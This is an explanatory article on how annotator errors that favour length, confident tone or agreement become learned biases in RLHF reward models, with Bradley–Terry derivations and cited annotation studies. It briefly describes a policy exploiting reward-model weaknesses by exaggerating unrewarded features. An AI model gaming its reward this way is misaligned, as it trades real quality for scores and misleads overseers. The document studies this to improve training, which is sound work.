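# How feature-correlated annotator errors become learned biases in reward models

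## How reward models learn from comparisons and when label errors average out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each response to a prompt a single score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. The model learns to give the chosen response the higher score. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

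Some of the recorded choices are wrong. Random mistakes weaken the signal without changing which responses it favors on average, so enough extra data makes up for them. But if the mistakes tend to favor an easily seen feature of a response, such as its length or its agreement with the reader, the reward model learns that bias as if it were a preference. More data of the same kind then only makes the model's estimate of the bias more precise, and the language model can raise its score by exaggerating a feature the annotators never meant to reward.

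### From a comparison to a trained policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the usual procedure. Developers take a language model already trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to give responses that the reward model scores highly. They use comparisons because it is hard to write down a single correct answer when tone or safety matters, but fairly quick to choose between two answers.

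The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The models were asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer, presumably because it was right. But that answer was also longer and more careful in tone, and the label doesn't record why the annotator chose it. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a reward model has to infer a scalar explanation from many such choices.

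The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring response A to response B equal the difference of their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training looks for the scores that minimize the average log-loss over all recorded comparisons,

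$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

A label that agrees with a gap of 2.2 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a label that contradicts it adds 2.3. For a single pair, each label pushes the gap toward the annotator's choice, with a strength equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. Suppose annotators choose A in a fraction $q$ of many comparisons, and the model gives A probability $\sigma$. The labels for A then push the gap up in proportion to $q(1-\sigma)$, and the labels for B push it down in proportion to $(1-q)\sigma$. The two balance when $\sigma = q$, so if nothing else constrains the scores, the model learns the frequency in the data, whatever produced that frequency.

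The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons could not recover the absolute level of the reward. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as length, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

For the last stage, write $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the model it starts from. The policy maximizes

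$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the first term is the average score of its responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's distribution of responses moves away from the starting model's. The number $t$ is the optimization pressure: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the harder the push towards high reward. Liu and colleagues give the reason for having a penalty at all, which is that a policy free to drift may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the same log-loss to the policy itself, with $\frac{1}{t}\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as an implicit reward, as Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, explain. Wrong labels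 therefore reach a DPO-trained policy too.

### Where developers still use preference rewards

Much current training doesn't need a reward model learned from comparisons. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run tests on code, and developers use the result directly as the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with such checks alone. Every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous check, so according to the report the team didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

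General assistants also have to answer questions that no program can grade. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines automatic checks for mathematics, code and tool use with several rounds of RLHF for chat. The chat rewards come from a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, human votes from the Arena comparison site and synthetic safety data. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, generative judges and reward models that output only a score. It describes the score-only models as efficient but more vulnerable to a policy that exploits superficial patterns.

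Other laboratories give less detail, but enough to show that they still use human preferences in training. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through preference selection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material. In 2025, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* described reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users.

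*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by contrast, drops conventional scalar reward models altogether. For hard-to-check tasks, it uses rubrics and has the policy network itself act as the judge, with only a small set of human annotations. If other laboratories do the same, training will use fewer human comparisons. That would reduce the problem of wrong labels but not eliminate it, because a generative judge that learns from human choices also learns from the mistaken ones. Language models also now supply many of the labels, which *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) lists among the reasons to treat preference data as noisy.

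### What counts as an error

A flip is a recorded preference that reverses the true one, but "true" is hard to define because there is no answer key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, in a cultural context, under time pressure and with some ambiguity, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. If one prefers a two-line answer and the other prefers the worked steps, neither has made a mistake, and a dataset with both choices records both preferences accurately.

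A label is a flip if the same annotator would have chosen the other answer with enough time, knowledge and care. For example, someone might pick the more confident of two medical answers but would have picked the other after looking up the dose. If the same person looks up the dose, finds both answers correct and still prefers the confident one, the label reflects their taste and is not an error. Some cases are hard to judge because it isn't always clear how much knowledge is enough, but this standard keeps ordinary disagreement from counting as error.

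It also defines the Bradley–Terry probability $p$ as the probability that a careful judgement favours response A. A value of 0.9 may mean that one careful reader in ten prefers B, before counting any label errors.

### Errors at a constant rate

The simplest assumption about errors is a single flip rate: every comparison has the same probability ε of being flipped, whatever the two responses look like. A recorded vote for A then arises in two ways. Either the careful judgement favours A and the record is right, or the careful judgement favours B and the record is flipped. Adding the two gives

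$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the observed probability is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. Response A still wins, by less. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that this is no accident of the numbers:

$$\tilde p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When ε is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the observed probability stays on the same side of one half as the true one, and only the margin shrinks. When ε is exactly one half, each label is equally likely to favor either response, so the labels hold no information about the true preference.

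The loss of margin is uneven once it passes through the Bradley–Terry formula. For pairs taken one at a time, with ε = 0.2:

| True probability | Observed probability | True score gap | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

No response can win more than 80% of recorded comparisons here, however good it is, so the large gaps suffer most.

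Collecting more labels can make up for the uncertainty that a constant error rate adds. Suppose several annotators label the same pair independently and the majority decides. At $p = 0.9$ with no errors, the majority of seven annotators is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If errors lower this probability to 0.74, the majority is wrong 8% of the time, and reducing that to 0.5% takes twenty-five labels. In practice, most pairs get few labels and the reward model pools evidence across similar pairs, but the effect is similar. A constant error rate makes each label less informative, and a developer can compensate by collecting more.

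More data does not restore the margin, because the estimate converges to 0.74 instead of 0.9. Recovering 0.9 requires knowing ε, which corrected losses use in training.

Despite the lost margin, the reward can still improve a policy. Nishimori and colleagues prove that any reward that ranks responses in their true order yields an optimal policy better than the starting model, provided that the starting model gives every response some probability and the responses are not all equally good. Smaller gaps do change the policy less. At the same penalty, a gap of 1.05 shifts the policy's log-odds between two responses less than half as far as a gap of 2.20, though a weaker penalty can roughly offset this.

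Flips at a constant rate are mostly, but not entirely, harmless, because they also produce data that the Bradley–Terry model can't fit exactly. Suppose careful readers prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under the model, they then prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. After flips at 20%, the three figures are 74%, 74% and 79%, which correspond to score gaps of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. The first two gaps add up to 2.09, not 1.34, so no three scores can match all the data. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, minimizing log-loss gives gaps of 0.82 between neighbours and 1.64 between A and C, which preserves the order.

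The correct ranking can be lost when annotators compare only some pairs of responses. Suppose a fourth response, D, is truly the best, 4.5 points above C, but annotators have compared it only with C. Its fitted lead over C is 1.35. If annotators have compared A only with B, and B only with A and C, then A's fitted lead over C is 2.09, so A wrongly ranks above D. Direct comparisons between A and D would work against this error.

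A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is consistent with label errors averaging out when they favour no feature of the responses. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from what a noiseless labeller would have recorded, but the scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted with a slightly looser fit. The paper hypothesises that noise needs more samples to average out. The labels came from the Bradley–Terry model itself, which puts most of the disagreement on close pairs and favours no feature, so the result is better evidence about undirected noise in general than about noise with a strictly constant error rate.

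Some errors that look systematic also reduce to a constant flip rate. Suppose an annotator favors whichever response appears first, flipping 10% of labels when the first response is truly better and 30% when the second is. If the platform randomizes the order, the better response appears first half the time, so every pair has an average flip rate of 20%. Nishimori and colleagues formalize this by randomly swapping positions, which merges the two flip rates into their average.

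### Errors that vary from pair to pair

Real error rates are unlikely to be constant. Someone comparing the weight of two melons by hand will often misjudge a pair that differs by a few grams but almost never a pair that differs by a kilo. If both hands judge weight equally well, the mistakes favour neither melon. In difficulty-dependent error, the flip probability likewise varies from pair to pair but does not depend on which response is truly better.

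*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this with a labeller that behaves as though every difference in quality were half its real size, so its accuracy on a pair it used to label correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. By the formula above, the added errors amount to a flip rate of about 25% on a pair that careful readers split 60–40, 19% on a 90–10 pair and 8% on a 99–1 pair.

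Annotator errors are directional when a label is more likely to be flipped if the flip favours a particular feature. For example, a shopper who judges which of two cereal boxes holds more by their height will often be wrong when the shorter box is deeper and holds more, and every mistake will favour height. An annotator who assumes the longer answer is more thorough makes directional errors, as does the labeller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Shuffling the order of responses on the screen doesn't remove this kind of bias, because the annotator favours the same response wherever it appears.

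Random errors and feature-correlated errors can produce the same overall error rate. Suppose the longer response is truly better in half of all pairs. One annotator flips 20% of labels regardless of length. Another flips 40% of labels when the shorter response is better and none when the longer one is. Both mislabel 20% of pairs overall, but only the second annotator's errors push the reward model towards favouring longer responses.

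## Why annotators fall back on surface cues when responses are hard to judge

An annotator who is trying to pick the right answer but can't tell which it is may judge by something easier to see, such as length. Their mistakes can then favour long answers even if they have no preference for length. Psychologists studied this kind of substitution for decades before anyone trained a reward model on human choices, and their account helps predict which answers annotators will mistakenly favour.

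### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, named this process attribute substitution. A person who has to assess one property of something, the target attribute, instead assesses a related property that comes to mind more readily. In an example from Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002), someone estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer according to how easily they can think of couples who broke up quickly. They understand the question but don't notice that they have answered a different one.

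The lecture's main evidence is a 1973 experiment about a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. One group of participants read a sketch of his personality and ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. Another group, psychology graduate students who knew about base rates, ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The experimenters had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the less popular fields, and they gave the second group good reasons to distrust it. A sensible likelihood ranking would therefore have followed the size of the fields, which had a correlation of −0.65 with resemblance. Instead, the average rankings for likelihood and resemblance had a correlation of 0.97.

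The result is persuasive because the experimenters made Tom resemble students in the less popular fields. Had he resembled students in the popular ones, ranking the fields by resemblance or by popularity would have given much the same order. Preference data often fails to separate two properties in this way. For example, the correct answer to the question about South Africa's president was also the longer one.

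### Two answers about a database

In Kahneman and Frederick's account, people substitute a related attribute for the one they mean to judge when the target attribute is hard to assess, the related one comes to mind easily, and they don't catch and correct the substitution. All three conditions can hold when an annotator compares technical answers.

Suppose a user asks how to add an index to a large table in a PostgreSQL database without blocking other people's writes. The first answer, two sentences long, recommends `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY` and warns against running it inside a transaction. The second answer runs to 600 words. It recommends the same command but wraps it in a transaction "for safety", and adds sections on monitoring and naming. The second answer fails because this command cannot run inside a transaction.

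To see that, an annotator has to know the rule already, look it up or try the command on a real database. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured how well people can judge correctness from reading alone. Participants saw a language model's answers with its ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates matched the model's accuracy much less well than the model's own confidence did, largely because they gave high ratings to answers on questions the model often got wrong.

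The annotator can judge the easier attributes almost at once, seeing which answer is longer before reading either and noticing headings and a confident tone within seconds. These features are also relevant, since people who know a subject well can usually say more about it. Agreement with the annotator's own view can also serve as a cue. Someone who has learned to put every database change inside a transaction may take the second answer's agreement with that belief as a sign that it is correct.

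The setting can create new attributes of this kind. Kahneman describes a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. An annotation form that asks about formatting just before the overall verdict could plausibly have a similar effect.

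According to Kahneman, people seldom question the substitute judgment, because it is relevant to the task, it comes to mind easily, and they feel confident in it. When they do correct a first impression, they usually correct it too little.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives a reason to doubt that asking annotators to explain their choices is a good safeguard. Fifty online participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. On four trials per participant, the justification page showed the rejected response as though the participant had chosen it. Participants missed the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate". The page did not show the two responses side by side, which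 made the swap harder to notice. Wu also didn't test which features led to the original choices, so the experiment is evidence about how poorly people check their verdicts, not about attribute substitution.

### Why a weak cue can decide a close comparison

A preference for length matters little when one answer is plainly better. It matters much more when the annotator sees almost no difference. To put numbers on this, suppose careful judgement favours the shorter answer by a score gap of $d$ in the Bradley–Terry model. The annotator perceives only a fraction $v$ of that gap, and the greater length of the other answer counts for $b$ in its favour. The probability that the annotator picks the shorter answer is then

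$$\sigma(v\,d - b).$$

With $b = 0.5$, a fairly weak cue, the results are as follows.

| Careful judgements favouring the shorter answer | Choices for it when the annotator sees the whole difference | Choices for it when the annotator sees a fifth of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 48% |
| 99% | 98% | 60% |

When the annotator sees everything, the cue lowers the probability by 12 percentage points for a true tie but by only about one point for a 99–1 pair. For a small $b$, the change is roughly $b\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability without the cue. This change is largest when $p$ is one half.

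The last column describes the database case. Most careful readers would choose the shorter answer, but the annotator can see very little of what makes it better. If length had no influence, the annotator's error would be difficulty-dependent, and they would pick the better answer in a 90–10 pair 61% of the time, whether it was shorter or longer. When length does influence them, they pick the better answer 48% of the time if it is shorter and 72% if it is longer, so the error becomes directional.

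If two answers are about equally good, choosing the longer one does the user no harm, but the label still counts in favor of length when the reward model trains on it. If the answers only seem equal because the annotator can't see why one is much better, choosing the longer one can also reward the worse answer.

More votes don't help in such a case. If each annotator independently chooses the better answer 48% of the time, a majority of twenty-five chooses it only 42% of the time. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) makes the general point that annotators can all agree and still be wrong, because they share the same biases.

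Labels on close pairs can also strongly influence the reward model. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set, choosing either the pairs with the largest score margins (clear pairs) or those with the smallest (close pairs). Reversing the labels on clear pairs changed one small model's preferences 23% of the time, while reversing those on close pairs changed them 40% of the time. A weak cue distorts the labels much less, since it biases those on close pairs without reversing all of them.

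### How well annotators spot errors in confident answers

The most direct evidence about annotators comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write a total of 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the responses, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. The researchers also checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true number of errors.

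The crowdworkers found far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. These are the shares of responses that each group marked as containing one, leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
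| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in the unsure answers at more than half the researchers' rate, but in the authoritative answers at about a tenth of it. Of the three tones, the authoritative one had the most errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers had a way to find the errors, since their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

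Hosking and colleagues expected complex language to make answers seem more trustworthy, but crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones. They missed many errors in both, and only assertiveness clearly changed how many they missed.

The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked 300 responses across five instructions, at most about 60 per row, so each of their percentages represents roughly 6 to 15 errors. They also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' rates come from many more responses, and the gap for authoritative answers is too wide for a few disputed cases to explain.

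Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations alone are weaker evidence than the error counts, because good answers may simply sound more assured. As with Tom W., the error counts separate sounding reliable from being accurate, since the answers that sounded most reliable were not the most accurate.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that annotators also judge accuracy by their general impression of an answer. Some crowdworkers saw a response that the model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions asked annotators to judge facts independently of the prompt. They still marked more factual errors in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether a response is good or bad, and that this opinion then influences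 their detailed ratings.

Factual errors also counted for little in the overall scores. In a regression of the scores on ten types of error, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators agreed closely about refusals, which are easy to spot, but they agreed less about factual errors because facts take work to check.

Hosking and colleagues cite a study in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. Readers preferred ChatGPT's answer 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

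### Ratings that change with the wording

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether annotators always have a preference to report. In the PRISM dataset, they found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Hardly anyone has a settled view about such a greeting, so if an annotator had to compare two of them, almost any visible difference could decide the label.

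They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. It includes three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words, and two of the pairs show the difference between scattered and directional errors. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences cancelled out, leaving almost equal averages of 48 and 49. In a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, a similar share, 24%, differed by that much, but the averages were 80 and 65. Most of the differences in this pair were in one direction, possibly because one version mentioned ignoring alarms. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how common either pattern is.

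Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators across the whole dataset tended to rate harm higher or lower. They grouped the prompts by theme and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points out of 100 lower on average than those of the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the change from removing inconsistent annotators, but the analysis gives it as the difference between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

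In simulated panels of five people, removing the inconsistent annotators also changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The detailed results list 17 prompts whose verdict changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. With panels this small, some verdicts on borderline prompts would probably change even if the two halves had the same standards.

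The measure of inconsistency is also imperfect, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will therefore show more variation too. I would not read the result as proof that the permissive annotators were careless, and it doesn't compare long responses with short ones. It does show that annotators who look noisy can differ from the rest in a consistent direction. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass any test that relies on repeated questions, because their choices are perfectly consistent.

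### Time pressure, expertise and fatigue

According to Kahneman, people are less likely to correct a first impression when they are short of time, doing another task at the same time, working at the wrong time of day or even in a good mood. Annotators are often short of time. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) notes that paying annotators per conversation encourages quantity and may lower quality, whereas hourly pay does the reverse. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of responses for errors, and median earnings were above £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore took less than three minutes, which is little time to check the facts in two responses and look for several other kinds of error.

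There is little direct evidence that time pressure makes preference labels lean towards surface features. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) provides fairly close evidence. Its participants judged whether claims were true, some with the help of retrieved passages or a model's explanations. The time they took was almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.10). Among those who saw only a model's explanation, slower judgements tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.54). Participants worked at their own pace and probably spent longer on difficult claims, so these figures can't show the effect of a deadline, but they suggest that a long response time is poor evidence of a good judgement. Participants who had help were also confident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

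Expertise helps only if the relevant knowledge comes to mind at the right moment. Someone who runs PostgreSQL every day will know the rule about transactions but may not think of it when judging a response. Most of the graduate students who judged Tom W. made the same mistake as everyone else. Statistical training did sharply reduce errors in a simpler problem, where people judged whether a woman was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because it is a special case of the first.

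Annotation guidelines can provide a similar reminder. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators' overall quality scores reflected errors more closely when the annotators had just checked for them. For the database answers, asking "Would this command run?" before asking which answer is better might help more than hiring a better-qualified annotator who reads mainly for style.

Fatigue is also a plausible cause, but the evidence is limited. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of stories, and the researchers timed them to look for tiredness. The fastest annotator kept a steady pace throughout, but took a median of only 108 seconds to read two 450-word stories and rate them on six qualities, which means reading at least 500 words a minute. The steady pace rules out a late decline in effort, but the annotator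 could have been skimming from the beginning.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that working conditions may have a different effect, in which annotators under prolonged stress, for example from reading distressing material, come to prefer answers that immediately validate a person's feelings. The paper sets out this hypothesis, a method for auditing what models write, and a plan for a pilot study of three versions of an open model, but they did not measure any annotators. They acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference ranking.

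In one of the paper's examples, stress affects 20% of the labels and makes an annotator 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, so a pair that would have split evenly splits 53–47. Hiring more people to work under the same conditions doesn't remove this three-point shift, even if each person judges independently. If people who share an employer and a schedule also tend to make the same mistakes, the extra labels add less information than their number suggests. In another example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

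### When length is a sensible guide

Longer answers are often better. They may include a necessary warning, a worked example or a step that the short answer skips, so an annotator who can't judge the content has good reason to use length as a cue. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. An annotator who can't tell which answer is better will be right 70% of the time by always choosing the longer one, but only 50% of the time by choosing at random.

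Kahneman made the same concession about shortcuts in general. His example is people judging a mountain's distance by how blurred it looks. Blur is a good cue because distant things usually look hazier. But people who rely on it overestimate distances on foggy days and underestimate them on clear ones. They know the weather and could correct for it, but mostly they don't.

Relying on length fails just as predictably when the shorter answer is better. This is common when a question has a one-line answer, when the extra text is padding, or when a longer answer makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong. For example, when Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound unsure, the answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. The researchers found fewer errors in these answers than in the ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers marked more.

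An annotator can use the cue correctly and still produce biased labels. If the longer answer is better 70% of the time, the annotator should start from log-odds of 0.85 in its favour and adjust for whatever difference in quality they can see. This is the formula for close comparisons again, with $b = 0.85$. If the shorter answer is better in a 90–10 pair and the annotator sees a fifth of the difference, they will choose the shorter answer only 40% of the time. That is a reasonable policy for someone who has to pick one answer and use it, but a developer who wants to learn which of these two answers is better gets a label that mostly reflects how good long answers are in general.

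The 70% figure also depends on which model wrote the answers. It might hold for a model that writes longer answers only when they contain more information, and stop holding once a policy has learned to write longer answers because they win comparisons.

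## How different patterns of error change the learned reward

If the same annotators supplied unlimited labels, chance variation would average out. The reward model would then learn either a weakened version of the true preferences or different preferences, depending on the pattern of the annotators' errors.

### Two flip rates for each pair

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies yes-or-no classification where some labels are flipped and the chance of a flip can depend on both the item and its true label. Its formula also works for preference data if each item is a pair of responses, A and B.

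Let $\eta$ be the probability that a careful judgement favours A, which earlier formulas called $p$. Let $\rho_+$ be the probability of a flip when the careful judgement favours A, and $\rho_-$ the probability of a flip when it favours B. A label for A is either a correct record of a judgement for A or a flipped record of a judgement for B, so the observed probability is

$$\tilde\eta = (1-\rho_+)\,\eta + \rho_-\,(1-\eta).$$

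Both rates can vary from pair to pair. If they are equal and the same for every pair, the formula reduces to the one for a single flip rate. Menon and colleagues assume that the two rates add up to less than 1. If they added up to 1, the observed probability would be $\rho_-$ for any $\eta$, and the labels would carry no information about which response is better.

Subtracting one half from both sides and regrouping separates two effects:

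$$\tilde\eta - \tfrac12 = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\left(\eta-\tfrac12\right) + \frac{\rho_- - \rho_+}{2}.$$

The first term is the true margin, shrunk towards zero. The second is a shift towards A if annotators make more mistakes when B is better, and towards B if they make more when A is better. The shift doesn't depend on $\eta$, so it is present even when the two responses are equally good.

### Errors that depend only on difficulty

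In difficulty-dependent error, the two flip rates for a pair are equal, so the shift is zero. If $f$ is their common value, the observed margin is the true one times $1-2f$, just as with a single flip rate, and the better response still wins in expectation as long as $f$ is below one half. But $f$ now varies, so the margin shrinks more on some pairs than on others. Suppose that in each of two pairs, careful readers favour the better response 90% of the time. In one pair the worse response gets a famous date wrong, and annotators flip 5% of the labels. In the other it has a bug deep in a long program, and they flip 30%. The observed probabilities are

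$$0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.66.$$

The true log-odds are 2.20 in both pairs, but the labels give about 1.82 for the first and 0.66 for the second. The labels make the second preference look much weaker than the first, though both estimates still have the correct sign.

Menon and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every flip rate is below one half and the classifier is flexible enough, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also predicts the clean ones as well as possible. They also bound the excess error of classifiers that fall short of the best. Excess error is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, with each mistake weighted by how clear the right answer was. If no flip rate exceeds $f_{\max}$, the excess error on clean labels is at most $1/(1-2f_{\max})$ times the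 excess error on noisy ones. This factor is 2.5 when the maximum flip rate is 30% and 10 when it is 45%.

A loss is symmetric if its values at a margin and at its negative add up to a constant. Such a loss has been proved to have the same best possible scores on noisy and clean labels. The log-loss used for reward models is not symmetric, and noise does change its fitted gaps, as the fall from 2.20 to 0.66 shows. But the fitted probability stays on the correct side of one half, so the model still picks the better response in that pair.

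They also tested this kind of error on handwritten digits. They took images of sixes and sevens, removed the borderline cases, and flipped labels more often for digits that were harder to tell apart. With 30% of the training labels wrong, a simple linear method still classified 94% of the test digits correctly. With 39% wrong, it classified 83% correctly.

Difficulty-dependent error alone does not create a preference for length. When a short and a long response are equally good, careful judgements split evenly, so $\eta$ is one half. The formula then gives an observed probability of one half for any flip rate, however hard the pair is to judge.

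Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make a related assumption about annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Accuracy on a pair is one half when the true scores are equal and rises with the gap between them. In their main example, the log-odds of a correct label are $\beta$ times the gap. The labels then follow a Bradley–Terry model with every score multiplied by $\beta$, so unlimited data recovers the correct order even if the annotators are poor. For example, if the scores of the responses to a prompt have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\beta$, only about 67% of the labels agree with the true order, but the fitted order is still correct.

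### When the location of errors matters more than their number

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) applies the same formula to pairs of recorded movements by simulated robots. The flip rate doesn't depend on which movement is truly better. The paper's experiments give some idea of how much the location of errors matters.

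In one experiment, a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balanced on a cart and chose the one where the pole was more upright. It got 46% of the labels wrong, only slightly better than guessing. But an agent trained on those labels scored −201, while one trained on labels with the same share flipped at random scored −2,237 (higher is better). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model making most of its mistakes on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. Two larger versions of the model made far fewer mistakes, but their errors did more harm than random flips. Each of those comparisons rests on a single run.

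In another experiment, Li and colleagues flipped every label on the pairs for which the reward model's current predictions were closest to even. With 30% of all labels flipped this way, a simulated running robot achieved an average return of 182, compared with 473 under random flips. The flip rate within the affected group was 100%, so the factor $1-2f$ was −1 and every preference in the group was reversed. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the result of Menon and colleagues. On a walking robot, these flips did less harm than random ones (498 against 363). The training method also tried to filter out wrong labels, so the returns partly measure how well the filter worked on each kind of error.

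### How one score has to fit every comparison

The guarantee for difficulty-dependent error covers a classifier that can treat each pair separately. A reward model has less freedom because the differences between its scores have to fit all the comparisons at once. Menon and colleagues point out two ways their result can fail to extend, and both can happen to a reward model. Varying flip rates can change which of two items has the higher observed probability, and a restricted type of model, such as a linear one, may have a different best fit on noisy labels than on clean ones.

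Suppose annotators compare responses A and B only with a third response, C. Careful readers prefer A to C 90% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, so A's true reward is 1.10 points higher than B's. But A's advantage over C is hard to see, and annotators flip 30% of the labels when comparing A with C, compared with 5% when comparing B with C. The labels then favour A over C 66% of the time and B over C 72.5% of the time. The fitted reward model scores A 0.66 points above C and B 0.97 points above C, so it ranks B above A.

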